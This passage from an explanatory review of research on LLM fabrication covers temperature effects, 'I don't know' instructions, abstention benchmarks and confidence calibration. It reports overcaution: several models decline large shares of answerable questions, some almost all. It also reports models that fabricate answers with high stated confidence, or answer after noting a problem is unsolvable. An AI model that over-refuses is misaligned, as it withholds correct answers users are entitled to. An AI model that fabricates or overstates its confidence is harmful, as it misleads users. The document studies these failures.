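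Roig's tables for the 32,000-token test give each model's fabrication rate at the temperature with the best overall accuracy and its lowest fabrication rate at any temperature. The largest difference between the two rates is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B (53.0% versus 49.5%). For 18 of the 35 models, the difference is less than 0.2 points. So a developer who switched from the most accurate temperature to the one with the least fabrication would usually have reduced fabrication very little.

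The choice of model matters far more than the temperature. In the same test, overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 97%, and each model's lowest fabrication rate ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. A model that is good at finding facts may still fabricate often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but at their best settings GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the probes and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%. The amount of text also matters. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of the probes when given 32,000 tokens of documents and to about 70% when given 200,000.

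There is also a reason to expect the best temperature to vary by model. As the earlier example of "I don't know" and "1912" showed, greedy decoding can make a model that usually abstains on a question do so every time, and a model that occasionally abstains never do so. Temperature zero should therefore help models that tend to decline and harm models that tend to answer. DeepSeek V3.1, one of the models most likely to decline, fits this prediction. With 128,000 tokens of documents, its fabrication rate on one platform was 7.7% at temperature zero and 9.8% at temperature 1. One model is weak evidence, but if other models follow the same pattern, it would explain why temperature zero did better in about half of the comparisons.

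Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI and developed the test in earlier work. The experiment includes no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so its fabrication rates may not apply to the products most people use.

### Endless loops

Roig found a much clearer effect of temperature on a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and never finishes its answer. Roig measured this by counting how often a reply hit the maximum permitted length. This hardly ever happened with 32,000 tokens of documents, but with longer documents it became common for some models, and it was nearly always most common at temperature zero.

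| Model and document length | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.4 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

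GLM 4.7 had the largest ratio, with loops 48 times as frequent at temperature zero as at temperature 1 (Roig calculated this before rounding). The ratio is high partly because loops almost disappeared at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of only about 7, but it produced no usable answer to one question in seven at temperature zero.

In Roig's explanation, a passage that has already appeared two or three times becomes more likely to be repeated. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so once that token is the next one in the repeated passage, decoding continues the passage and makes its following token more probable too. Sampling occasionally picks a different token, which can end the loop. If each repetition had a 5% chance of ending the loop, only about 8% of loops would last 50 repetitions. Roig did not test this explanation directly, and suggests that later work examine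 whether loops can also be prevented by a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

Users can see that an endless reply has gone wrong, so it is not a fabrication, but it still leaves their question unanswered. At temperature zero with 128,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 looped on only 0.29% of questions. Roig calculates that a company with 1,000 users, each asking ten questions a day, would still have about 640 failures a month, compared with none at temperature 1. Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 for many business uses. For long documents, the loops support that advice more strongly than the fabrication figures do.

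### A weak model at a high temperature

Low temperatures can still protect a model from its own less probable words, and the benefit seems to be greatest for weak models. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested four older models with about seven billion parameters each. The models answered medical questions with the help of a supporting text. To score an answer, the researchers broke it down into simple statements, each linking two things by a relation, and measured how closely these matched the statements in a reference answer. A perfect match scores 1. These are the results for MesaQA, a set of consumer health questions:

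| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.693 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.641 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.649 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.644 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.556 | 0.466 |

Three of the models scored about the same at temperatures 0 and 1, but the score of Falcon-7B, the weakest, fell by almost a quarter. Its score on the other question set, PubMedQA, also fell, from 0.454 to 0.385. A likely explanation is that a weaker model assigns more probability to poor continuations, so sampling at temperature 1 picks them more often.

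The results don't show that the temperature has to be exactly zero. On MesaQA all four models did slightly better at 0.3 than at 0, while on PubMedQA all four did slightly worse. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. The scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so they don't show how much of Falcon's decline came from false statements rather than rambling or missing information.

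### Changing the temperature and the instruction

Few experiments have combined the two guardrails. In *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kabakuş (2026) tested three small models (Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini) on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. Kabakuş compared a plain prompt, a prompt with worked examples and a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know", each at different temperatures.

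The choice of prompt significantly affected all three models, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect. The worked examples produced the highest average F1 score, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The "I don't know" instruction brought the answers closer to the references in meaning but made them less precise, which Kabakuş attributes to the models refusing too often.

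These measures are poorly suited to judging a fallback. "I don't know" shares hardly any words with a typical reference answer, so it gets a low F1 score whether it replaces a fabrication or a correct answer. Even the best prompt scored only 0.19 out of 1, and a true answer in different words can score as badly as a false one. The experiment is fair evidence that the prompt mattered more than the temperature for these small models, but it does not establish how many fabrications or how many correct answers the instruction prevented.

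It also leaves open whether temperature changes how often a model uses its fallback. Testing this would require counting the "I don't know" answers at each temperature and checking what the model would have answered instead.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature while keeping a fallback in the prompt. Its benchmark contains 100 excerpts about well-known subjects, each with twelve questions, and parallel versions with invented names, numbers and dates. A third of the questions ask for information missing from the excerpt. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the excerpt and to reply "Cannot be determined" if the excerpt doesn't settle the question.

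| Model and version of the text | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, real text | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, invented text | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, real text | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, invented text | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

Accuracy was highest at temperature zero in all four rows, but the largest drop at temperature 1 was only 1.2 points. The two models differed by more than 20 points. Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models do better on familiar material only under greedy decoding, and they found the same advantage of about 3 points at every temperature. The percentages combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so a small gain elsewhere could offset a small rise in fabrication. Still, Qwen3.5-27B is a recent reasoning model, and its results agree with Renze and Guven's results from much older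 models.

### Why temperature zero still gives varying answers

Temperature zero also often fails to make a model give the same answer every time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil and colleagues ran identical inputs repeatedly at temperature zero, with the same computing setup and a fixed seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws). The questions came from eight tasks, including college mathematics, accounting and logical deduction, and all had a fixed list of possible answers.

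*PromptResponse* (2026), a study of prompts for programming tasks, summarises results from five models in which accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run, and the best and worst cases differed by up to 70%. Individual answers can change much more than average accuracy does, because a question that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right. A single run at temperature zero is therefore a poor basis for comparing two settings or prompts, and Roig was right to repeat the runs at zero as well as those at higher temperatures.

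The variation begins with the rounding described earlier, which makes the result of an addition depend on its order. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number. If 10²⁰ is subtracted from itself before 0.1 is added, the result is 0.1.

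The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that the order changes mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. This happens on other types of chip as well as graphics chips. Many engineers had instead assumed that the order changed because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence.

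A longer answer has more chances to contain a near-tie that such a shift can reverse. If this happened at one token in a thousand, an answer of 20 tokens would have a 2% chance of containing at least one reversal, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are therefore especially prone to these reversals.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab published replacement code for the affected calculations, which gives the same result for any batch size, and used it to run the open model Qwen3-8B deterministically. Customers of commercial services usually can't control how these calculations are run. Software versions can matter too. In Roig's experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 at temperature zero fabricated answers to 6.4% of the probes on one platform and 14.4% on another, a larger gap than most of the differences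 between temperatures. Roig suspects the cause was that the platforms ran the model on software versions about two months apart.

A developer may also replace the model it offers under a given name. *PromptResponse* cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones dropped from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Setting the temperature to zero does not protect users from such changes.

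Users cannot set the temperature on some recent models, including GPT-5 and the Claude models mentioned earlier. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 software requirements and repeated the task three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, even though the output varied. For 33 of the requirements, GPT-5 produced the same number of valid test cases in all three runs, though the cases themselves could differ.

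### Repeatable answers and true answers

A model can also be consistent and wrong. DeepSeek V3, an older model than V3.1, gave highly repeatable results, but it fabricated answers to 28.9% of Roig's probes at temperature zero on one type of chip and to 28.6% on another. Renze and Guven's results also suggest this, since accuracy on many problems was near zero across ten attempts.

For this reason, researchers need to measure consistency and correctness separately. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) does so with multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. Anyone can check whether two runs gave the same letter, but checking whether the letter is right requires an answer key. A user who asks a chatbot the same question twice can check only for consistency, which at temperature zero reveals almost nothing about whether the answer is true.

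Repeatable output also helps developers investigate errors and tell whether a new prompt has changed anything. Renze and Guven recommend temperature zero for problem solving because, in their tests, it made results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. Their problems were short, however, and with long documents the endless loops Roig reports can make temperature zero the less reliable choice.

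## Experiments that tell the model it may say "I don't know"

Changing the temperature alters few answers, but telling the model it may say "I don't know" can alter most of them. This instruction removes both wrong and right answers, so its value depends on how many of each it removes.

### An instruction, a separate check, or both

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested both an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient and a separate check. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) each answered 50 questions with the instruction alone, with the check alone, with both, and with neither.

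Only ten of the 50 questions came with a text that answered them. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain. Of these, ten had no text or a text without the answer, ten had two sources that contradicted each other, ten had a text that was on topic but lacked the answer, and ten were unanswerable but came with a demand for a confident reply.

The check computes a score for how poorly supported an answer is:

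S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the agreement among three answers sampled at temperature 0.7, P is the overlap between the original answer and the answer to a rephrased question, and C is the share of the original answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If S is above 0.55, the check replaces the answer with an abstention.

| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Hallucination | Abstention |
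|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | No instruction | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| | Instruction | 94% | 6% | 76% |
| | Check | 76% | 24% | 56% |
| | Both | 96% | 4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No instruction | 62% | 38% | 42% |
| | Instruction | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| | Check | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| | Both | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | No instruction | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| | Instruction | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| | Check | 82% | 18% | 62% |
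| | Both | 98% | 0% | 82% |

(Accuracy includes justified abstentions, so a perfect system would score 100% and abstain on 80% of the questions.)

Hintsanen concludes that getting close to zero hallucinations required both mechanisms. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, because with those models the instruction alone removed every hallucination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the check prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions.

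The check failed mainly on contradictory sources, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still answered seven questions in ten. The model would pick one source's answer and repeat it every time in words from the supplied text, so none of the three components of the score indicated a problem. The instruction caught these cases, but it also made both models decline one of the ten answerable questions, which the check never did. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate of over-abstention reliably, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

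The check also requires many calls to the model, about 22 per question. Like any check that compares repeated answers, it is weaker at temperature zero. A would nearly always be 1 there, so the check would block an answer only if P and C added up to less than 0.35. Hintsanen acknowledges this problem but did not test it.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with no text supplied. These are the abstention rates:

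| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Check | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 100% |

In this test, accuracy equals the abstention rate, so every answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" for every question would score 100%. The test can't measure how many correct answers are lost through abstention, although TruthfulQA questions have true answers and the models could surely have given some of them.

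The check's high scores here also follow largely from its formula. With no text, C is zero, so the check passes an answer only if A + P is at least 1.35. If the three sampled answers all differ, A is one third and the check blocks the answer for any value of P. The 62% for GPT-3.5-turbo is more informative, because it shows that a weaker model often failed to follow an instruction that the two stronger models followed every time.

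### Many kinds of unanswerable question

Fifty questions written for one experiment cover few of the ways a question can lack an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The rest concern events after the model's training, ask for a subjective opinion, leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary detail. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog might state the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

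The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. Size made almost no difference within the Llama 3.1 family, where recall was 66% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 68% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

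Kirichenko and colleagues then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. They used it to tell the models to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to question the user when a question was unclear or contained false assumptions. Recall rose for both ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly.

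High precision is some evidence that a model doesn't decline too many questions, but precision depends on the mix of questions. In a set of 90 unanswerable questions and 10 answerable ones, a model that declines all 100 has a precision of 90%. Precision also doesn't measure whether the model would have answered the declined questions correctly.

Training a model to reason made it worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had an average recall of 46%, against 66% for the Llama model it was made from. For s1.1 32B, recall was 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, even though both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions.

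### Answering only from supplied documents

Many products search for documents first and then tell the model to answer only from those documents. In practice, the documents can make the model more likely to answer, although they should also make it easier for the model to decline when the answer isn't there.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated questions by whether their documents contain enough information for a definite answer. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the information sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the questions, after matching human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

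All three of the larger models abstained less once they had documents:

| Model | Abstention without documents | Abstention with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is welcome, because the documents often supplied the answer. But when they did not, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence, even if it doesn't answer the question.

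Blocking every answer whose documents are insufficient would lose many right answers, because models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. They sometimes supplied a missing fact from training or guessed correctly between two options. The loss matters to users who want a true answer, though not to those who want only what the documents support. To avoid it, Joren and colleagues combined the judgment of whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own confidence, and had the model abstain when the combination predicted an error. This improved accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

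Documents can also be flawed in ways that are harder to spot than a missing fact. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) has two tests. The first started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the experiment could answer from a document. The researchers then changed the question or the document, for example by giving a company two different revenues or removing the name of its chief executive. Mild changes left the question answerable, but stronger ones meant the model should abstain. The second test did the same with several documents per question.

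The experiment tested more than 30 models. A model that declined to answer had to choose a code for the reason, and a wrong code counted as a failure, so the scores understate how often the models declined when they should have. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%.

With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but when it declined, it often chose the wrong reason. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Most of these were probably over-abstentions, because GPT-4o had answered the original versions correctly. Across all the models, those that missed fewer flawed questions tended to decline more sound ones (correlation −0.78), so a cautious model in this test was not necessarily better at telling flawed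 questions from sound ones.

### The right answers that disappear

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured over-abstention directly with PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, all of which have right answers. They asked each model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and whenever it did so, they required a best guess in a second step. Their published rates work out as follows for every 100 questions:

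| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Justified abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, instruction | 23 | 6 | 45 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no instruction | 56 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, instruction | 48 | 23 | 20 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B, no instruction | 31 | 66 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction | 0 | 0 | about 70 | about 30 |

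(Rounding makes one row add up to 101.)

The same instruction had very different effects on different models. With it, GPT-5 mini gave almost no wrong answers, but only half as many right answers as without it. Gemini still gave most of its right answers and about half of its wrong ones. Llama answered only two questions per thousand.

### When the instruction pays

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In an invented example, a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. A mild instruction makes it decline 30 of the questions it would get wrong, but also 12 that it would get right. A strict instruction makes it decline 36 that it would get wrong and 30 that it would get right.

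If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c, the model's total is 60 − 40c without an instruction and 48 − 10c with the mild instruction. The mild instruction gives the higher total when c is above 0.4, which is the 12 right answers lost divided by the 30 wrong answers avoided. In general, an instruction raises the total if c is greater than this ratio of right answers lost to wrong answers avoided.

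| | Right | Wrong | Total if c = 0.25 | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 | −140 |
| Mild instruction | 48 | 10 | 45.5 | 38 | −2 |
| Strict instruction | 30 | 4 | 29 | 26 | 10 |
| "I don't know" to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If mistakes do little harm, as in a brainstorming session, giving no instruction is best. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the mild instruction is best. The strict instruction is better than the mild one only when a mistake does more than 3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, because switching from mild to strict loses 18 right answers and avoids 6 wrong ones. If a mistake does more than 7.5 times as much harm, the model should not answer any questions.

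The model also has to abstain on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If an instruction made it decline half of the questions at random, 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones would remain. That would help only if c were above 1.5, and then declining every question would be better still.

The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the instruction. Suppose the mild instruction has the same effect on 100 easier questions, of which the model would otherwise get 95 right and 5 wrong. The model then declines to give a fifth of its right answers (19) and three quarters of its wrong ones (fewer than 4). The instruction helps only if a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who tests an instruction on hard questions and then uses it on easy ones may therefore make the product worse.

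By the same calculation, the instruction in the PopQA experiment was worth using with GPT-5 mini if c was above 0.5 and with Gemini if c was above about 0.4. These thresholds are low, but PopQA is hard, and the models would have got about half the questions wrong. Llama's threshold was also about 0.5, but always answering "I don't know" would have worked just as well.

Zong and colleagues also designed a longer prompt, the I-CALM of their title. In it they ask the model for a confidence figure, state the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and list principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt GPT-5 mini gave 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 23 and 6 under the plain instruction, or about 14 more of each. The longer prompt is therefore better for GPT-5 mini only if a wrong answer does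 less harm than a right answer does good.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

If the right amount of caution depends on the penalty for a mistake, a prompt could state that penalty and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose this kind of open rubric for tests. It works only if models change their behaviour when the stated penalty or threshold changes.

Some models partly follow instructions about when to abstain. The experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and told models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%.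 A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule would never have abstained at that threshold.

Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem and abstained too rarely. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one with which the model always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way was reasonable for studying how confidence affects behaviour, but it also shows how much a model's apparent compliance with an instruction can depend on the wording.

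Moon separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the number. The experiment used twelve versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule and its threshold. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates on 500 factual questions:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
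|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models more cautious, slightly reduced abstention with either prompt. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. When the prompt permitted abstention without giving a threshold, the abstention rate was 55%.

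A high abstention rate can therefore make a model appear to follow a strict threshold when it is reacting to the words "I abstain". With the extra line and a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined to answer 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483 questions, it got 32% right, so about 155 of the abstentions were over-abstentions.

One possible explanation is that the models cannot estimate their chance of being right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asking whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt,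 raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

These are small models, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, report similar behaviour from more capable ones, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer instead of a confidence threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, so the confidence needed to justify answering ranged from 9% to 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models answered nearly every question regardless of the penalty. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

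Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model, using a program that withheld an answer if the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash's score, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5 nano's rose from −0.69 to just below zero. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for declining every question. An outside rule can enforce a threshold that a model fails to apply, but it still lets through wrong answers given with high stated confidence.

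A larger reward for abstaining can change a model's behavior even when a larger penalty for wrong answers does not. In one experiment by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence. With a penalty of 100, that threshold rises to 99.4%, but the model still gave about 90% of its right answers and about half of its wrong ones. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the share of right answers it gave to 68% and the share of wrong ones to 22%. The model still wasn't calculating the best choice, because with 40 points for abstaining and at most 1 for answering, it should have abstained every time.

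A number in the prompt is therefore a poor way for a developer to control when the model answers. Changing "75%" to "90%" may have no effect, while changing another line may make the model stop answering. Developers can only find out by counting the outcomes for their particular model and prompt.

### When the model gives no sign of doubt

Instructing a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure works only if the model internally distinguishes answers it has learned from ones it is making up. If a false date is as probable to the model as a true one, no wording can make it decline the false date and give the true one, and the instruction can only make it decline both more often.

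The PopQA results suggest that abstentions separate wrong answers from right ones, but only partly. Under the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. For Gemini the figures were 47% and 16%. Both models' abstentions fell on wrong answers much more often than chance would produce, which is why the instruction helped. Llama declined almost every question, so its abstentions didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

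Sometimes a model expresses doubt and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues removed necessary details from a mathematics problem in *AbstentionBench* about a ladder sliding down a wall. In its written reasoning, s1.1 32B noted several times that the problem did not give the ladder's length. It tried lengths of its own, found that they did not fit, and then chose one of the four options as its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, in which reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it cannot.

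An instruction that permits "I don't know" can help in the ladder problem because the model's own text already contains the grounds for abstaining. The minor painter from the earlier example can be harder. If the network has learned the wrong year from a mistaken source and gives it a probability of 99%, the instruction will probably not prevent the error, because the model's output probabilities show almost no uncertainty.

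## Calibration studies: whether confidence can decide when to abstain

A separate check that withholds low-confidence answers is only as good as its confidence score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 ways of computing such a score into three groups. Some use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, some ask the model how confident it is, and some compare several answers to the same question.

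Any of these scores can be miscalibrated. To measure this, researchers group answers with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If a model gives every answer 95% confidence but only half are right, its calibration error is 45 points.

A score can also rank wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 100% if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 50% if the scores are random.

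For a fallback, how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones matters more than whether the confidence values are accurate. If a model's confidence is always 20 points too high, the developer can raise the threshold by 20 points, but changing the threshold can't fix a model that often gives wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones.

### Token probabilities

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer scores 36% and a 200-token answer scores 0.0035%. Researchers therefore often take the Nth root of the product, where N is the number of tokens, which gives 95% in both cases.

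Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter or word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and used the probability the model assigned to "true" as the confidence score. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

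*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that exam answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% tended to be right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Post-training can damage this calibration. OpenAI noticed the problem in GPT-4 in 2023, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) shows which kind of training can cause it, using versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also been trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and imitation training penalise a model when its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the data, but preference training does not.

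Long written reasoning causes a different problem, because the average token probability can stay high even when the solution is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, tested eight open models on competition mathematics, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The average token probability had a calibration error of 42 points, so it must have been around 92% when only 50% of the solutions were right. This is probably because most tokens in a solution copy earlier text or complete a formula, so they are nearly certain even if one bad step has made the result wrong.

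Li and colleagues got better results by counting the tokens where two models strongly disagreed about what should come next. Their score starts at 95% and drops 9 points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%. Its average calibration error was 13 points. The test's equal mix of right and wrong solutions may have helped, because it suits a score that ranges from 5% to 95%.

### Confidence stated in words

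Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but users can still ask a model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the early study *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that these ratings were often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

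Newer models are still overconfident, but this depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets, such as law school logic puzzles, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

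To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked each model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. Each model also estimated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real chance from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, reasoning models' average confidence was much closer to the real chance (53.5% against 54.2%) than that of the other models (66.5% against 52.8%).

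In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 four-option questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence would score

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

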